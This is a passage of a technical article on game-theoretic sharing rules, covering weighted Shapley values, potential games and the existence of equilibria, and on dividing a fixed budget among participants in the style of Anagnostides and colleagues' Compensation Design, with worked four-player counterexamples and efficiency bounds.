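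The pairs of workshops at the northwest and southeast sites isolate one dividend. When players 1 and 2 meet with player 4 present, they incur the loss of {1,2} and the loss of {1,2,4}. When they meet without player 4, they incur the loss of {1,2} twice. The two cases therefore differ only in the second loss. A second loss of {1,2} lowers each of their payoffs by 1, whereas the loss of {1,2,4} lowers player 1's payoff by 0.67 and player 2's by 1.33. Under rule B, either loss lowers each of their payoffs by 1, so their payoffs are 13 and 7 in all four profiles, and every profile is an equilibrium.

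A similar game exists for any two dividends of the same sign that i and j divide in different ratios. There is always a fraction between two different ratios, and its numerator and denominator give the number of copies of each workshop to build. If one dividend is a gain and the other a loss, both players would prefer to meet where the gain is, so the square has an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use a longer, less symmetric construction for this case. However, the two-site game is enough if each site has both kinds of workshop, in numbers that make meeting there a net gain for one player and a net loss for the other.

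The earlier example with workshops X and Y and proportional Shapley shares violates the same condition.

### Ratios around a cycle

Rule D passes the test for pairs, since players 1 and 2 divide both of their joint losses equally and no other pair has two losses to divide. But its ratios are inconsistent across pairs. Player 2 bears twice as much as player 3 when those two share a loss. Since players 1 and 2 bear equal portions, this suggests that player 1 should also bear twice as much as player 3. Instead, player 3 bears twice as much as player 1.

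This becomes a game when players 1, 2 and 3 each choose left or right. Each side has three workshops for players 1 and 2, two for players 2 and 3, and two for players 1 and 3. Players use all the workshops meant for them on the side they choose. The two sides are identical, so a player's payoff depends only on who else chose the same side.

| Player | Loss from being with player 1 | Loss from being with player 2 | Loss from being with player 3 |
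|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | – | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | – |

Player 1 would rather be with player 3 than with player 2, and would rather be alone than with either. So player 1's best choice is always the side without player 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 always wants to be on the opposite side from player 3, and player 3 on the opposite side from player 1. With only two sides, the three players cannot all get what they want, so there is no pure equilibrium.

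Rule B changes two entries, so that player 2 loses only 2 from being with player 3, and player 3 loses 4 from being with player 2. Players 1 and 2 now want to be on opposite sides, which is possible, and player 3 is indifferent between joining either of them, so the game has an equilibrium.

The general condition applies to cycles of three or more players. Each pair of neighbours in the cycle is assigned a smallest set that contains both and has a non-zero dividend, provided that at least one of them receives something from it. The product of the portions that go to the first neighbour in each pair must equal the product of the portions that go to the second. Rule D fails this condition because one product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and the other is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18.

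### One weight system

The last step combines all these portions into one weight system. If two players receive positive portions of the same dividend, they belong to the same priority class, and the ratio of their portions is the ratio of their weights. We can find the weights of others by starting from one player and following a chain of these ratios. The cycle condition ensures that two chains leading to the same player give the same weight.

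If one player receives a positive portion of a dividend and another member of the set receives nothing, the first belongs to a higher class. The cycle condition prevents contradictions in this ranking. Suppose player 1 took all of the dividend of {1,2}, player 2 all of the dividend of {2,3}, and player 3 all of the dividend of {1,3}. One product would then be 1 and the other 0, which violates the condition. The condition also excludes the earlier example in which player 1 ranked above player 2 but both shared equally with player 3.

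For rule B, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 1 and 2. Player 4 receives nothing from the loss of {1,2,4}, so player 4 is in a lower class, where any positive weight works. Of the five rules, only rule B is both safe and budget-balanced.

The marginal-contribution rule guarantees an equilibrium because it divides a different worth function, the total payoff it distributes, as the Shapley value would. The joint dividends of that function are −4, −6, −6 and −6, and the rule splits each of them equally among the players involved. When all four players take part, they produce 1, but the rule distributes −11.

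### Whether potential games are necessary

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* proves that if a sharing rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every resource game, it also gives every one of those games a potential. Despite what the title could suggest, an individual game can have a pure equilibrium without having a potential, as equal division between two workshops showed in the standard example.

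With several priority classes, the potential may be only a generalized ordinal one, but every sequence of profitable moves still ends. Any local rule that guarantees that equilibria exist therefore also guarantees that players who keep making profitable moves will reach one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues find this surprising, because potential games are only a small subset of the games that have an equilibrium.

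The result is less surprising given how freely we can choose the action sets under the theorem. Suppose two players can go round a cycle of four profitable moves while everyone else stays put. The game may have an equilibrium elsewhere, but if we remove every action that the cycle does not use, the four remaining profiles form a game without a pure equilibrium. A safe rule therefore cannot allow such a cycle in any game. This argument does not prove the whole theorem, because a longer cycle may skip some of the profiles that its actions make possible, and one of those may be an equilibrium.

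### Players who can choose only one resource

Most applications restrict the players' action sets, and other rules can then guarantee an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a rule that Marden and Wierman devised for coverage games in which each player selects only one resource. In a coverage game, a resource has a fixed worth as long as at least one player selects it.

Under proportional division with several prizes, players who claim the same prize divide it in proportion to their weights. With three or more players of unequal weight, this rule is not a generalized weighted Shapley value, but a pure equilibrium still always exists if each player can claim only one prize.

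To prove this, we divide each prize by the total weight of its claimants and list the results from lowest to highest, counting an unclaimed prize as infinite. A player moves only if the new prize will then pay more per unit of weight than the old prize did before the move. The old prize's entry rises because one claimant has left. The new prize's entry falls but stays above the old prize's original entry. The list therefore rises in lexicographic order with every profitable move, so the moves must end. The same argument covers participation games in which those who join divide a fixed prize, since we can treat a positive outside payoff as a private prize.

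An equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if players can claim several prizes at once. Suppose that every prize is worth 20 and that players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 3, 1 and 1. The northwest and southeast sites of the square have one prize each. The northeast and southwest sites have two each, and player 3 always claims a share there. Player 1 again chooses north or south, and player 2 chooses west or east.

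| Where players 1 and 2 meet | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| at a single prize | 15 + 2 × 15 = 45 | 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 |
| at two prizes, with player 3 | 20 + 2 × 12 = 44 | 20 + 2 × 4 = 28 |

Player 1 wants to meet at a single prize and player 2 wants to meet at two prizes, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Between these extremes, the theorem of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking on proportional shares still applies, because the payment per unit of weight never rises when more players claim a prize. If each player could claim any three of the six prizes, an equilibrium would exist. The square does not allow this, because player 1 has to exchange all three prizes at once.

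These results concern one rule. A more general question is which action sets leave the generalized weighted Shapley values as the only rules that guarantee an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe this as a challenging open problem. Gopalakrishnan, Nixon and Marden returned to the case in which each player chooses one resource in *Stable utility design for distributed resource allocation* (2014). They found that other rules work in particular applications but that the limitation to Shapley values mostly persists, and they did not settle the case completely.

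Designers can also avoid the theorem by giving up local rules. Von Falkenhausen and Harks study games in which each player chooses a single resource or a basis of a matroid, and allow the shares at one resource to depend on what happens at others. They determine which profiles can be equilibria under such rules, then construct rules that produce them. *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* (2020) studies the design problem of Chen and colleagues with rules that can draw on more information about the network. With enough information, a designer could choose a different weight system for each network, and every network would still have a pure equilibrium.

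## Dividing a fixed budget in proportion to Shapley values

Many payers set aside a fixed sum instead of paying out whatever the participants produce. A video platform, for example, might divide a monthly budget among the creators who upload. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides and colleagues study a payer who has a budget B and knows the worth v(S) of every set S of participants, but not the private cost c_i that each player i bears by taking part. Only players who take part are paid. If the payer knew the costs, it could choose the players it wanted, pay each slightly more than their cost and offer the others nothing. Because it doesn't, it must announce a payment rule that depends only on who takes part and never pays out more than B in total.

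A natural rule divides the budget in proportion to Shapley values:

payment to i = B × (i's Shapley value in S) / v(S).

The payments now add up to B, whatever the participants produce. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a game with this rule may have no pure equilibrium, even when worths are submodular and extra participants never lower them. They also show that this can happen however small the costs are relative to the budget.

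In May 2026 Parallel, which sells web access to AI agents, launched Index, a scheme that pays publishers whose work the agents use. Parallel (2026) bases the payments on an estimate of each source's Shapley value in the work an agent performs. Fortune (2026), which takes part in the scheme, reports that Parallel shares advertising revenue with publications. Neither Parallel nor Fortune describes a fixed budget. This matters because paying every source a constant fraction of its Shapley value would preserve the potential, while dividing a fixed pool in proportion to Shapley values could destroy it.

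### Four players who never settle

The counterexample has four players, who produce 20, 17, 48 and 41 alone. Some pairs duplicate part of each other's work. Players 1 and 2 together lose 2 in this way, players 2 and 3 lose 5, players 2 and 4 lose 10, and players 3 and 4 lose 31. The worth of a set is the sum of what its members produce alone, minus the losses of all the pairs in it. For all four players it is 126 − 48 = 78. (These are the paper's numbers for one member of a family of examples, multiplied by 78 to make them whole.)

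Let the budget also be 78. The costs of taking part are a quarter, a sixth, a fifth and a third of the budget, or 19.50, 13, 15.60 and 26.

Player 3 always wants to take part. The Shapley value splits each pair's loss equally, so player 3's value is 48 − 2.5 − 15.5 = 30 when everyone joins, and at least as high in smaller sets that include player 3. Since no set is worth more than 78, the payment to player 3 never falls below 30, which is above the cost of 15.60. Any equilibrium must therefore include player 3, which leaves eight sets to check.

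| Participants | Worth | Shapley values | Payments | A profitable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | 68 | 20, 48 | 22.94, 55.06 | player 2 joins for 13.50 |
| {1,2,3} | 78 | 19, 13.5, 45.5 | 19, 13.50, 45.50 | player 1 leaves |
| {2,3} | 60 | 14.5, 45.5 | 18.85, 59.15 | player 4 joins for 26.65 |
| {2,3,4} | 60 | 9.5, 30, 20.5 | 12.35, 39, 26.65 | player 2 leaves |
| {3,4} | 58 | 32.5, 25.5 | 43.71, 34.29 | player 1 joins for 20 |
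| {1,3,4} | 78 | 20, 32.5, 25.5 | 20, 32.50, 25.50 | player 4 leaves |
| {3} | 48 | 48 | 78 | player 1 joins for 22.94 |
| all four | 78 | 19, 8.5, 30, 20.5 | 19, 8.50, 30, 20.50 | player 1 leaves |

The first six rows form a cycle, because {1,3} remains when player 4 leaves {1,3,4}. No set is stable, so the game has no pure equilibrium and no potential of any kind. Each move in the cycle gains the mover only between 0.50 and 0.65.

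### Where the potential is lost

Suppose the payer kept the same budget but paid each participant exactly their Shapley value. The payments would never total more than 78, and it would be an equilibrium for only players 2 and 3 to take part. They would receive 14.50 and 45.50, which covers their costs. Player 1 would get only 19 by joining, and player 4 only 20.50, so both would stay out. As in any participation game with Shapley shares, the HMC potential minus the participants' costs is an exact potential. It reaches its maximum of 33.90 when only players 2 and 3 take part, which is the only equilibrium.

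Players 1 and 4 do not duplicate each other's work, so neither affects the other's Shapley value. The scaling still makes player 4's payment depend on whether player 1 joins. When player 1 joins players 3 and 4, the worth rises from 58 to 78, and the payment per unit of Shapley value falls from 1.34 to 1. Player 4's payment drops from 34.29 to 25.50, which no longer covers the cost of 26. Without this drop, the cycle would break at {1,3,4}.

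Scaling the Shapley values by B/v(S) violates balanced contributions, the condition for an exact potential. With player 3 present, player 4 loses 8.79 when player 1 joins, while player 1 loses only 2.94 when player 4 joins. Both changes would be zero without the scaling. A constant factor would preserve balanced contributions, but B/v(S) can change whenever a player joins or leaves.

If the payer always spends the whole budget B, equal division is the only rule that can have an exact potential, so any rule that pays participants unequally to reflect their contributions lacks one. A rule has an exact potential only if it is the Shapley value of its own distributed payoff. Here that payoff is B for every non-empty set of participants, so the participants are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives them equal shares.

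### Equal division of the budget

If each of k participants receives B/k, the exact potential is

B(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) − the sum of the participants' costs.

Each platform then works like a resource in a congestion game, so this repair also works when players choose among several platforms.

Equal division performs well in the four-player example. There is an equilibrium in which players 1, 2 and 3 take part and player 4 stays out, because each participant receives 26 and player 4 would get only 19.50 by joining. The three participants produce 78 in total, the most that any set of players can produce.

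But the rule doesn't take into account what people contribute. Suppose twenty accounts produce 0.01 each and cost nothing to run, and a writer could produce 1,000 at a cost of 10. With a budget of 100, the accounts all take part and receive 5 each. The writer stays out because joining would bring in only 100/21, or about 4.76. Total output is therefore 0.20, when it would be 1,000.20 if the writer joined. The ratio of possible to actual output grows without limit as the writer becomes more productive.

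Unequal weights help a little. In a weighted Shapley value of the constant payoff B, a lower weight brings a higher payment because the player bears a smaller share of the negative dividends of pairs. A payer could therefore give low weights to people it expects to contribute a lot. But the weights don't depend on who takes part, so they cannot reflect whether two participants duplicate each other's work.

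### Marginal contributions divided by the worth

The second repair pays player i

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

When worths are submodular, marginal contributions add up to at most v(S), so these payments never exceed the budget, but they often fall short of it. If all four players take part in the example, their marginal contributions are 18, 0, 12 and 0, which leaves 48 of the 78 unspent.

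Suppose every cost is below B and consider a player i outside S. Joining is profitable if

B × [v(S and i together) − v(S)] / v(S and i together) > c_i,

which we can rearrange to

(1 − c_i/B) × v(S and i together) > v(S).

Multiplying both sides by the factors 1 − c_j/B of the players already in S shows that joining is profitable exactly when it raises

Φ(S) = v(S) × the product of (1 − c_j/B) over the members j of S.

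The same calculation in reverse shows that leaving is also profitable exactly when it raises Φ, so Φ is an ordinal potential if every non-empty set has positive worth. If some sets have zero worth, Φ stays at zero when a player with a positive cost leaves one of them. Anagnostides and colleagues break this tie by comparing total costs, which still rules out cycles.

In the four-player example, the factors are 3/4, 5/6, 4/5 and 2/3.

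| Participants | Worth | Product of the factors | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 48 | 4/5 | 38.40 |
| {1,3} | 68 | 3/5 | 40.80 |
| {2,3} | 60 | 2/3 | 40 |
| {3,4} | 58 | 8/15 | 30.93 |
| {1,2,3} | 78 | 1/2 | 39 |
| {1,3,4} | 78 | 2/5 | 31.20 |
| {2,3,4} | 60 | 4/9 | 26.67 |
| all four | 78 | 1/3 | 26 |

The potential is highest at {1,3}. If player 2 joined, the worth would rise from 68 to 78, and player 2 would receive 10 at a cost of 13. The set {2,3} is a second equilibrium, since every set that differs from it by one player has a lower Φ. Players 1 and 3 together receive the entire budget because they duplicate no work. Players 2 and 3 receive 15.60 and 55.90, which leaves 6.50 unspent.

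### Several platforms

The product potential works when players decide whether to join a single platform. It also works when they may join at most one of several platforms, if the budgets are equal and each player's cost is the same at every platform. Player i, at a platform with participants S, receives B[1 − v(S without i)/v(S)]. Switching from one occupied platform to another is therefore profitable exactly when it raises the product of the two platforms' worths. A player alone on a platform receives the whole budget, so we compare outcomes first by the number of occupied platforms, and then by the product of those platforms' worths and the participants' cost factors.

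The guarantee fails once players can join several platforms at once. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 produce 1, 1 and 2 at any platform, regardless of who else is there. The marginal-contribution and Shapley payments are then identical, and they divide each budget in proportion to these numbers.

As with proportional shares of a cable's fixed price, weights that reproduce the payments to every pair fail for the full set. The pairs require weights of 1, 1 and 1/2. With all three players present, these would give player 1

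B(1 − 1/2 − 2/3 + 2/5) = 0.233B,

but the rule pays 0.25B. The rule is therefore not a generalized weighted Shapley value, and some resource game that uses it has no pure equilibrium. If the players produce 3, 1 and 1 instead, one such game is the earlier square of prizes, with each prize as the budget of a platform.

An ordinal potential also may not exist when players decide how much to contribute to a single platform. If they divide a fixed prize in proportion to effort, their expected payoffs are those of a lottery contest, in which each player's chance of winning the prize is proportional to effort. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) cites a proof by Ewerhart that these contests have no ordinal potential when the players are not all alike. If they are alike, there is a best-response potential. A player's best reply to the others maximizes this function, but other profitable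 moves may lower it. A contest without an ordinal potential may still have a pure equilibrium.

For players who can each choose any combination of actions, Anagnostides and colleagues replace the changing divisor v(S) with a fixed target R. They define

F(S) = B × v(S)/R, but never more than B,

where S is now the set of all chosen actions. Each player receives the amount by which their own actions raise F. This is the ordinary marginal-contribution rule with F in place of v, so F minus the total cost is an exact potential. Capping F at B keeps it submodular, and the payments stay within the budget.

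With R = 78 in the four-player example, the players receive exactly their marginal contributions, and {1,3} is the only equilibrium. In general, R is hard to choose. If it is too high, the payments are too small to attract people, and if it is too low, the participants may reach the cap early, after which newcomers earn nothing. A good target is between half and three quarters of the highest worth the budget could buy, but that worth depends on the private costs. The paper's rule is therefore to draw R at random from a range of values and announce it, or sometimes to offer the whole budget for the single most valuable action instead. With m possible actions, each affordable on its own, the expected worth is at least a constant times 1/log m of the optimum. Without using the private costs, no rule can guarantee a better order of magnitude.

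### Finding an equilibrium

Under the marginal-contribution payments for a single platform, every sequence of profitable moves ends, but it may be exponentially long. Finding a pure equilibrium is also PLS-complete.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove both results with a problem about dividing a network. In the maximum-cut problem, the points of a network split into two groups, and the aim is to make the total weight of the links between the groups as large as possible. The paper turns each point into a player. Those who join form one group, and those who stay out form the other. One extra player costs nothing and produces an enormous amount, L/γ, where γ is a tiny number. Each ordinary player adds L plus the resulting change in the weight of the cut. With a budget of 1, the payment to a newcomer is then approximately

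γ × (1 + change in the cut/L).

Every ordinary player has a cost of γ, so a player gains from joining only if that enlarges the cut. For small enough γ, a pure equilibrium corresponds to a cut that cannot be enlarged by moving a single point to the other group. Finding such a cut is a standard PLS-complete problem, and some sequences of improvements take exponentially many steps. Because γ can be arbitrarily small, having budgets that are large relative to individual costs does not make an equilibrium easier to find.

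Additive worths are easier. If player i produces v_i whoever else takes part, joining is profitable as long as the others produce less than

θ_i = v_i(B − c_i)/c_i.

Consider the sum of v_i v_j over all pairs of participants, minus the sum of v_i θ_i over all participants. When player i joins, this quantity changes by v_i times the difference between what the other participants produce and θ_i, so every profitable move lowers it. If the v_i are whole numbers with sum W, we can replace each θ_i with a nearby whole or half number without changing any decision. Each move then lowers the quantity by at least 1/2. Its range is of order W², and so is the largest possible number of moves.

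### How much worth the budget buys

The optimum is the highest worth of any set whose total cost is at most B. Let λ be the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. Under the marginal-contribution payments, the optimum is at most

(2 − λ)/(1 − λ)

times the worth in any pure equilibrium. The ratio approaches 2 as individual costs become small.

To prove this, let S be an equilibrium. A player outside S would receive at most c_i by joining, and so would add at most v(S) × c_i/(B − c_i) to the worth. By submodularity, adding all the missing members of an optimal set raises the worth by at most the sum of these amounts. Their costs total at most B, so the sum is at most v(S)/(1 − λ), which gives the bound.

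In the four-player example, the costs add up to 74.10, so the optimum is 78. The two equilibria produce 68 and 60, much more than the bound of 2.5 for λ = 1/3 guarantees.

No rule of this kind can do better than a factor of 2. Suppose that twenty players each produce 1, ten of them at no cost and ten at a cost slightly above B/11, where B is the budget. The budget could cover everyone's costs. But once the ten players with no cost participate, a rule that pays interchangeable players equally can offer an eleventh at most B/11. The other ten therefore stay out, and total output is 10 instead of 20. Anagnostides and colleagues extend this limit to deterministic rules that treat interchangeable players differently, provided the rule never charges participants and guarantees a pure equilibrium for all costs up to λB.

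The guarantee weakens when one player's cost can use up most of the budget. For n players with costs of any size, every deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least the square root of n − 1. A random choice between two rules avoids this. With probability 1/3, the payer announces that the whole budget will go to the player who produces the most alone, and otherwise it uses the marginal-contribution payments. The expected worth is at least a third of the optimum, if indifferent players do what the payer prefers.

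All these constant bounds rely on submodularity. For the slightly wider class of worth functions that are the maximum of several additive functions, no rule that looks up only polynomially many worths can guarantee a factor much better than the square root of n. If some participants lower the worth and have no costs, no rule with non-negative payments can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

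### Efficiency without a pure equilibrium

Shapley payments can be efficient even when no pure equilibrium exists. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over sets of participants under which no player would expect to do better by committing in advance to always taking part or always staying out. Such a distribution always exists, and players who use certain simple learning rules approach the set of these distributions over time.

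The cycle in the four-player example gives one when each of its six sets occurs with probability 1/6. The table compares each player's expected payment minus cost with what that player would get by always taking part. Always staying out would give the player zero.

| Player | Expected gain from the distribution | Expected gain from always taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
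| 3 | 30.22 | 30.22 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.52 |

Nobody gains by making either commitment. The average worth is (68 + 78 + 60 + 60 + 58 + 78)/6 = 67, or 86 per cent of the optimum. This is close to the worth at the better of the two pure equilibria under the marginal-contribution payments.

For submodular worths, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the optimum is at most 2/(1 − 2λ) times the expected worth of any coarse correlated equilibrium when λ is below 1/2. A second bound, 2 + 1/(1 − λ), holds for all λ below 1 and is tighter when costs are larger. If no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget (λ = 0.1), the first bound is 2.5 and the second is about 3.1.

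Both bounds hold for Shapley payments as well as marginal-contribution payments. The proof requires only that each participant receive at least B times their marginal contribution divided by v(S). When worths are submodular, each participant's Shapley value is at least their marginal contribution, so Shapley payments meet this requirement.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can produce more than the optimum. Suppose the budget is 1 and two players each produce 1 at a cost of 0.60. Together they would cost 1.20, which exceeds the budget, so the optimum is one participant and a worth of 1. Let both take part with probability 2/3, and let each take part alone with probability 1/6. A participant receives 1 when alone and 1/2 when both take part, so each player's expected gain is 0.40/6 − 0.10 × 2/3 = 0. A player could not gain more by committing in advance to take part or to stay out, so this is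 an equilibrium, and its expected worth is 5/3. The budget limits only the payments, so the payer never spends more than 1, and when both take part the players bear the remaining 0.20 of the cost themselves.
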